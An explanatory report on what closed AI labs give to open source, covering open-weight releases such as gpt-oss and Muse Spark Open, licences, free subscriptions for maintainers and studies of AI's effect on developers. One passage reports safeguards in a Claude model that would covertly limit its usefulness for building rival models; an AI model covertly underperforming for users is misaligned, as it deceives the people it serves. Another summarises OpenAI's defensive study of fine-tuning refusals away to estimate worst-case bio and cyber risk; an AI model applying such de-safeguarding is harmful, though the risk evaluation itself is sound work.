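# What closed AI labs give to open source: models, research or AI tools

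## What closed labs can share with open source

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. A closed lab is a company that offers its best AI models only through its own website, app or API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all closed labs, but they also contribute to open source. All three publish research, and OpenAI and Google have released models that anyone can download, though these are weaker than the ones they sell. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered open-source developers free use of models that the companies do not release for download.

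A lab with a strong model has four broad options. It can release the model itself. It can publish how it made the model, meaning the training method, code and data. It can publish a finding, such as a mathematical proof, while revealing little about the system that produced it. Published methods and findings both count as research releases. Or the lab can keep all of this private and offer tool access, letting open-source developers use the model on the lab's machines for free or at a discount. The choice affects diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to other developers and users.

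### What AI companies take from open source

AI companies use open source heavily and also contribute to it. PyTorch, a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks, started at Meta. In 2022, Meta handed the project to a new foundation inside the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects (*Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*). The new foundation's governing board members came from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. JAX, a similar library, came from Google, and Triton, a language for writing fast code for graphics chips, came from OpenAI.

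Anthropic lists all three as development tools in its documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025. It therefore built its flagship with free code that began at three of its competitors. Google trained its own closed models with JAX, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, and Google DeepMind (2026) lists JAX again for a robotics model in July 2026. The PyTorch Foundation quotes a Meta product director as saying that ChatGPT is built on PyTorch. These tools usually run on Linux, the open-source operating system on most of the world's servers.

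Maintainers review changes to an open-source project, fix it and publish its releases. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*, a page inviting maintainers to apply for free tools, also includes sorting through bug reports and guarding security in the job. The PyTorch Foundation credits Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia with supplying engineering work, hardware or expertise for PyTorch's automated testing, but many smaller projects have no such backing.

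AI has increased the workload of open-source maintainers. The Linux Foundation (2026) described "an unprecedented influx of security findings", many from automated systems, reaching maintainers who lack the means to sort and fix them. It was announcing $12.5 million in grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the same announcement that money alone would not solve a problem that AI tools were causing. The labs therefore have a practical reason to help, apart from generosity, because they run this code and their products have added to the strain on its maintainers.

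### Weights and what they leave out

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that chain that the model has learned. Training starts them at more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and a fairly short program to run them can use and alter the model without the developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

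The download usually does not include the training data or the full training code. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more for an AI system to count as open source. Its Open Source AI Definition keeps the four freedoms of the software movement: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To qualify, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must still describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

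The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of research that the extra material makes possible. Researchers working with Olmo, a model from the nonprofit institute Ai2, inserted new information into the training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. They used the full dataset and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Nobody could run that study with only the finished weights. The study used slightly more than the definition requires, though, because the Open Source Initiative lists intermediate checkpoints as only "nice to have".

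Some critics think the definition is too weak. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the real source code of a neural network because it programs the model, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. In this report, "open-source AI" has the Initiative's meaning, and "open-weight" describes a model with public weights and little else.

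Fully open models exist, but far fewer people use them than open-weight models. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) compared monthly downloads in May 2025. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million. Pythia, a fully open family from the research group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a comparable Olmo model had 29,000.

### The gradient of release

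AI releases fall on a scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gave this scale its usual form, with six levels. Fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, can't be used by anyone outside the developer. Staged release comes next, as when OpenAI released its 2019 model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Hosted access lets people use a model through the developer's own interface. API access lets them build on the model, and perhaps adjust it, while the developer can still monitor and limit what they do. Downloadable models come next, followed by fully open ones such as BLOOM, which a community of more than a thousand researchers built in public.

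Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other levels are degrees of access. GPT-2's staged release, for example, ended with the model available for download. At the middle levels of the scale, a lab can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected users. Restricting access to selected users works tolerably for a hosted model but badly for a download, because one recipient can pass the file to another. Somebody leaked the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion to the general public 12 days after its hosted release.

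According to Solaiman, more openness helps outside research and audits and spreads power more widely, but makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman's gradient grades access to a system, so a research finding has no natural place on it. A lab can publish a proof while keeping the system that produced it fully closed.

A model's position on the scale also doesn't show whether people can use it. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), separates release from access and works out the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 11 chips, or 12 to leave room for the longest inputs it accepts. At early-2025 prices of roughly $25,000 a chip, 12 chips cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. Storing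 each weight in a single byte, with some loss of precision, lowers the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. Small models need much less hardware, and an 8-billion-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it, or pay another company to host an open-weight model for them. They then depend on the host instead of the developer, but they can change hosts.

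### Licences

A licence sets out what the recipient may do with the files. Permissive licences allow almost anything, including sale, as long as the recipient keeps the copyright notice. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. Most open-weight models that people call "open" without qualification use one of two permissive licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 both use Apache 2.0. Programmers wrote these licences for code, and the Linux Foundation has since published OpenMDW, which also covers a model's weights and data, according to TFiR.

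Other developers write their own terms. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, sorts the added conditions into a few types:

- Revenue gates. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once revenue passes $20 million.
- Branding. Products built on Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama". Lambert thinks such clauses have mostly failed to stick.
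- Limits on use. Early versions of Google's Gemma came with terms under which Google could restrict use remotely.

Lambert says that none of these are open-source licences and that courts have tested few of them. An untested condition can still matter a good deal, because large companies' lawyers will read it, even if hobbyists won't.

### Five tests

The four forms of sharing differ in whether the recipient can inspect what is shared, modify it, run it independently, and use it to build a rival. They also differ in whether the recipient loses it if the lab changes its mind. The comparison below describes the typical case.

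| What the lab shares | Inspect it? | Modify it? | Run it independently? | Build a rival with it? | Lose it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished numbers, not their origins | Yes, by further training | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, unless the licence adds conditions | No, though some licences are revocable on paper |
| Methods, code and data | Yes | Yes | Only after paying for a training run | Yes, at the cost of training | No |
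| Findings | Yes | Yes, by extending them | Mostly nothing to run | Only if the finding is about building AI | No |
| Tool access | Outputs only | Only as far as the lab permits | No | Within limits that the lab sets | Yes, at any time |

The top two rows together make up open-source AI. The entry about revocable licences is based on Llama, whose terms are explicitly revocable, as Tan and colleagues point out. Meta could in principle withdraw permission to use the model, but it could not delete copies people have already downloaded.

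Under the *Codex for Open Source Program Terms*, OpenAI gives maintainers free tools for a limited time. The company explicitly reserves the right to revoke any benefit "for any reason in its sole discretion" and to end the programme whenever it likes.

The rival test is the least clear of the five for a lent model. Labs try to restrict distillation, in which a user trains another model on a closed model's answers so that it acquires some of the closed model's abilities. They sometimes restrict other AI development too. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes safeguards in the 2026 model Claude Fable 5 that would have covertly limited its usefulness for developing competing models. After researchers objected, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible, but it did not say it would remove them.

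### Two positions

One camp holds that only released models and methods make outsiders independent. A lab can reprice, alter or withdraw anything it lends, so a developer who builds on a lent model depends on decisions somebody else will make later. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as its owner wants. Outsiders also need the methods, because with weights alone they can adapt this year's model but cannot make next year's. David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma argues in Fortune (2026) that sharing knowledge is most valuable now, and closing the field most harmful, because the methods behind today's models are far from settled. Tan and colleagues consider it irrelevant that anybody can use a chatbot today, because "access is not governance". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter with many corporate signatories, adds the safety argument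 that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many teams can examine and repair an open model.

The other camp holds that lent tools deliver much of the benefit while still letting the lab stop misuse and pay for research. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its GPT-3 models through an API instead of releasing them. Sales would fund further research. The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so a hosted service would reach more small companies than a download. The company could also cut off harmful users, which nobody can do after a release. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. The company would not have seen the hackers if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

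Funding is a real difficulty for the first camp, because training a model costs far more than writing ordinary software. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, raises the possibility that open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", if reports that their makers distil closed models are true. Maintainers in particular can also get a better tool through free access to a closed model than they would from an open model they could keep. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin (2026), head of the Linux Foundation, welcomes free access to a closed Anthropic model on the grounds that advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets.

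Supporters of open and closed models agree on more than their slogans suggest. OpenAI's 2024 statement supported both open and closed models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The signatories of the July letter accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. The two sides disagree mostly about models near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. There they draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can recall released weights, which is exactly why developers who fear losing access want them. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence took years to roll out. The signatories, writing with cyberattacks in mind, argue that defenders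 need models as good as the attackers' own. Amodei doubts that wide access reliably favours defenders and wants developers to test each sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

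## Weights released by closed labs: gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open

OpenAI and Meta both sell access to closed models and have also released the weights of others. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Each company kept a stronger model closed at the time.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The larger has 116.8 billion weights and the smaller 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

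The two models use a mixture-of-experts design. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the larger gpt-oss model, each of the 36 layers contains 128 small networks called experts. For every token, a router scores all 128 experts, sends the token to the four with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. The model therefore uses only 5.1 billion weights, about 4% of the total, for each token. This makes it much faster than a model of the same size that uses every weight, but the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory because the next token may go to different experts.

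OpenAI stored most of the weights in 4.25 bits each to save memory. At the more usual 16 bits, the larger model would fill about 234 gigabytes and need at least three 80-gigabyte chips. The released version takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on one chip. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

OpenAI released both gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, but kept back the training data, the training code and the base model. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Researchers need the base model to measure what the later training changed. The model card describes the data in a few sentences, as trillions of tokens, mostly about science, coding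 and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous material, especially in biology. It states that the later training resembled that of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, but doesn't detail the procedure. By the Open Source Initiative's definition, gpt-oss is only open-weight, even though its licence is a standard open-source one.

OpenAI published some supporting code, including the program that splits text into tokens and basic versions of the web-browsing and programming tools the models learned to use. This code is enough to run the models properly, but far from enough to rebuild them. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run alone would cost about $4.2 million.

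The model card compares gpt-oss with o3 and the smaller o4-mini and o3-mini, all closed OpenAI models of the time. In maths, coding and tool use, the larger gpt-oss model generally beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini. On HealthBench, a test built from conversations about health, it nearly matched o3. Its scores varied a good deal by language on MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that human translators put into 14 languages.

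| MMMLU score in August 2025 (%) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| Swahili | 60.7 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Yoruba | 50.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Average of 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 |

The larger open model trailed o3 by 6 points in French and by almost 16 in Yoruba. OpenAI had suggested that open models could matter most in global health, where money is short and patients' privacy is a concern. The weak scores in African languages make that less likely, at least for this model. All these figures are now out of date, since OpenAI's closed models had reached GPT-6 by the autumn of 2026.

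### OpenAI's test of a maliciously altered model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this measures the wrong thing. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing or becomes better at something harmful.

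OpenAI therefore did this itself, making private versions of the larger model that were as capable in biology and cyberattacks as its researchers could make them. The researchers reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then compared the altered versions with o3 and with the leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from China.

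The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High danger level. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss was about level with the open-weight models in biology, or slightly ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged 3 to 5 points more than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available to download, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field.

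Nobody can recall released weights, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge its marginal risk, meaning how much an attacker would gain from it that other downloads did not already offer. This comparison works reasonably well for a single release but less well for a long series. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass, and the total increase can still be large. Only a fixed limit such as High would stop the series, so the result against o3 is more important than the comparison with other open-weight models.

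The study has several limits. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This works against OpenAI's case, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. The other limits are less reassuring. The biology tests were mostly harmless stand-ins, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the simulated computer networks were simpler than those of real companies. OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI that can improve itself, but did not fine-tune gpt-oss for it because it considered the model far from the threshold. The researchers also assumed an attacker with technical skill, a budget in the millions of dollars and the methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

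The study also gives reason to doubt a popular safeguard, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. Halving the material had no substantial effect, though stricter filtering might work better.

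### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

OpenAI was known for closed models when it released gpt-oss, whereas Meta had made its name in AI with open weights. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models includes four Llama releases between February 2023 and July 2024, and nothing from Meta after that. Llama 4 hurt the company's reputation. Meta admitted raising Llama 4's benchmark scores by using specialised versions that it never released, while the public version did worse (Fortune, 2026).

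Meta then started again with a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept the weights closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, but also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Open and closed releases followed in quick succession.

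| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| By 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Open, Meta's own licence |

On 10 August, Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched five days before. In an essay summarised by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg argued that powerful AI should not belong to a handful of companies and that the United States needs open models of its own to compete with Chinese ones. The analyst Nick Patience (2026) offers a more commercial explanation. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, he calls the policy a way of getting Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not control. Muse Glimmer, for instance,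 runs on a laptop.

When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it. Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, although Meta was by then doing the same with Muse Wonder.

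Kitson suggests European law as a further motive, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. The exemption probably does little to explain the release of Muse Spark Open. It applies only to open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Meta's licence contains restrictions that no open-source licence would have. Muse Glimmer fits the exemption better.

### Muse Spark Open

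Muse Spark Open is about seven times the size of the larger gpt-oss model. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, using 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta intends it for coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself and uses other software to do it.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasises that the model runs on two linked Apple Mac Studio desktops, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so it fits on the pair only if compressed to about one byte per weight or less. On this setup, the model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon, without sending anything to a data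 centre.

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, explains that this training should make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters that surround Meta's own services. That should help against casual misuse, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a skilled attacker could train the refusals away. In its announcement, Meta reports that the model met the company's own thresholds for release and promises a full evaluation later, but does not mention a fine-tuning test like OpenAI's.

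Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Muse Spark Open trails Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, by much more. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Muse Spark Open ranks behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from that summer. Meta announced Muse Spark Open with the words "we want everyone to have access to the best models", days after launching Muse Wonder, which could not be downloaded.

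Muse Spark Open had mixed results against its competitors in Meta's own benchmarks, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). It scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3 scored 85. Muse Spark Open came first among the models Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools a task requires.

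### Licences that share revenue

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open that lets developers adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. Companies that host the model for others need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million, but accounts differ on the period. Riley reports $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, while Lambert's post on the release gives $20 million a month, counted across a company's whole business. A mid-sized hosting company could therefore need an agreement under Riley's account but not under Lambert's.

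The licence also bans military and critical-infrastructure uses and, like Llama 4's, requires a "Built with" label. Its terms cover the model's outputs too, which Lambert thinks leaves it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Internal research is allowed. Overall, Lambert thinks licences have not yet determined which models people adopt, but that an unusual licence is an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

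Amazon chose a similar arrangement for Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights that it released on 1 December 2026. Ergo has an acceptable use policy and a revenue-sharing licence, which requires companies that sell access to the model to give Amazon part of the income. OpenAI gets no such share from companies that host gpt-oss. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and co-host Florian Brand describe such licences as increasingly common, though Lambert does not know whether they earn enough to last. The release surprised both of them because Amazon had shut its advanced AI lab in July. Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model under their own control and worried about depending on China.

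### Adoption and later rivals

Llama remains the clearest American success in open weights. Zuckerberg announced in March 2025 that downloads of Llama models had passed one billion. Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads that May, ten months after its release. Download counts are higher than the number of users, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

Researchers were still using gpt-oss a year after its release. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from eight families, including both sizes of gpt-oss. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their APIs on the day it was released. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. A model well behind the leaders can therefore still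 attract many users.

Gpt-oss fell from near the top of the open-weight rankings to far down them in 14 months. Every model that Lambert's timeline lists after gpt-oss, up to August 2026, is Chinese. By October 2026, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of every Western one except Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection AI.

Muse Spark Open seems to have led the American open-weight models for three weeks. On 5 November, Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small. Lambert rates it about equal to GLM 5.3 and calls it the top American open model before Ergo. Ergo then scored about 38 on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with the low 30s for GLM 5.3 and the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest leading Chinese model.

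### Do companies release only what no longer earns money?

Sceptics suspect that companies give away only models that have stopped making money. The timing of these releases somewhat supports this, because each company launched a better model for its customers at about the same time. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o3 and o4-mini in ChatGPT, two days after gpt-oss. Meta launched Muse Wonder just before Muse Spark Open.

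Other facts don't fit the suspicion well. OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for release, and it came close to o4-mini, which developers were still paying to use through OpenAI's API. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 when the model was five days old and can't have known by then what it would earn. It released them ten weeks after the closed launch, and the model shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3, which was then about six weeks old. The licences are also evidence against the suspicion. Meta would hardly require a separate agreement from large hosting companies if it thought there was no money left in the model, and the same goes for Amazon and Ergo.

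The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that these companies don't release the weights of models that compete with their best ones. Wang has more or less said so for Meta. But release dates and benchmark scores alone can't show whether the motive is profit or safety, because either could lead a company to hold back its strongest model. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was safe to release partly because it was weaker than o3. It could not have made that argument for ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from the same summer, which it was already treating as High capability in biology.

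The sceptics' point also matters less to people who don't need the highest-scoring model. The August 2026 study of reasoning could examine gpt-oss because OpenAI lets users see the model's full written reasoning, and the researchers could run the same fixed version repeatedly. However, research on a weaker model may not hold for the stronger ones that most people use. A company can train Muse Spark Open further on its own code with free software that Meta supports. A hospital can run the smaller gpt-oss on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. For work that needs the most capable models, Lambert thinks the American open models of October 2026 had moved from "largely irrelevant" to "behind but relevant".

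## Free AI subscriptions for open-source maintainers

In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began offering open-source maintainers six months of a paid AI subscription. Recipients don't get the model weights, but the models they can use are stronger than gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open.

### Who qualifies and what they receive

Anthropic announced Claude for Open Source on 27 February 2026. It offered free subscriptions to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, or a million downloads from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 7 March, the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had launched Codex for Open Source, which also gave away a subscription with a list price of $200 a month. By late November, Anthropic had changed both its thresholds and the plan it gives away.

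| | Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | Anthropic, late November 2026 | OpenAI, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Claude Max | Claude Ultra | ChatGPT Pro, including the coding agent Codex |
| Length | Six months | Six months | Six months |
| Main thresholds | 5,000 stars or a million npm downloads | Any one of several, such as 200,000 monthly downloads from any registry | No published numbers |
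| Places | 10,000 | 10,000, unless Anthropic raises the cap | No published cap |

Anthropic's launch thresholds favoured popular projects. A small library can be part of thousands of programs and still have few stars, because most people who run those programs never see its page. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* give more weight to how much other software depends on a project. A maintainer can qualify if 500 other projects or 100 published packages depend on their work, or if they belong to the core team of a recognised project, such as the Linux kernel or the programming language Rust. People whose projects miss every threshold may still apply and explain why the project matters.

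The newer rules also admit people who don't maintain an important project but have had at least 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted by other people's projects in the past year. This threshold could tempt people to submit trivial changes in bulk, so Anthropic reserves the right to ignore trivial or automated activity and to disqualify applicants who pad their records. Meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee acceptance. Anthropic notifies only the applicants it accepts, and applicants can't appeal.

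The free subscription ends after six months. People who already had a paid plan go back to paying for it unless they cancel, and Anthropic promises to email them at least 30 days before billing resumes. Everyone else returns to the free plan. Recipients can apply again if the programme is still open, under the rules in force at that time. Anthropic may charge recipients for use beyond the plan's allowance, and may publicly name them and their projects.

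OpenAI invites core maintainers and people who run widely used projects. It also offers some of them API credits for automated jobs, such as checking new pull requests, and access to Codex Security, a tool for finding weaknesses in code. Recipients can keep using rival coding tools such as OpenCode or Cline. OpenAI's terms include no publicity clause and no renewal process.

### How much the subscriptions are worth

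At launch, Anthropic's offer was worth up to $1,200 a person at list price, or up to $12 million if all 10,000 places were filled. That is close to the total of the Linux Foundation's 2026 grants, although maintainers can't use a subscription to cover living expenses.

The subscriptions probably cost Anthropic well under $12 million. For a maintainer who would never have paid $200 a month, Anthropic pays only for the computing power they use, and many won't use their full allowance. If the maintainer was already paying for the $200 plan, Anthropic also gives up six months of fees. Outsiders can't work out the total without knowing how many recipients were already customers.

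OpenAI's API credits come from an older $1 million fund, the *Codex open source fund*. It allows up to $25,000 per project, so it would support only 40 projects if each received the maximum.

Neither company's programme pages give the number of maintainers accepted or renewed. Anthropic's first six-month subscriptions would have begun to expire in late August 2026. The company was still taking applications in late November with the cap at 10,000, which suggests it had not filled every place.

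Maintainers' experiences of applying have varied. In a June 2026 discussion of OpenAI's programme on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one maintainer whose two projects had 5 million and 2 million monthly downloads reported applying to both companies and hearing from neither. Maintainers of Mycli and CodeRunner did receive subscriptions from OpenAI, as did Philip O'Toole, who maintains the database rqlite. O'Toole planned to use his for coding, review and sorting through bug reports.

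### Do AI tools help maintainers?

The best-known experiment on this question found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

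Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after code review.

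Becker and colleagues found that the average time developers took was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved 20%. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other developers or later models. These developers knew their code unusually well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

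METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time.

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did admitted holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial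 can no longer measure by how much.

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building a dashboard nobody urgently needs. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of developers.

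METR's experiments mostly measured the writing of code, but what maintainers often lack most is time to review it. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which reads a pull request and comments on possible bugs, though a human still decides whether to merge it. They compared 689 maintainers who adopted the tool with 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. They measured how each adopter's work changed after adoption and subtracted the change over the same months among maintainers who had not yet adopted it.

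After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster, with a merge rate about 4% higher at any given moment. The rate for bot pull requests it had reviewed was about 21% lower.

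Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool makes review more efficient but adds to the total burden. But maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. The figure for bots is especially hard to interpret, because the researchers compared bot pull requests with all the pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, including those from people. Bot pull requests may be slower to merge with or without Copilot. Most of these bots also followed fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears, and were not AI agents.

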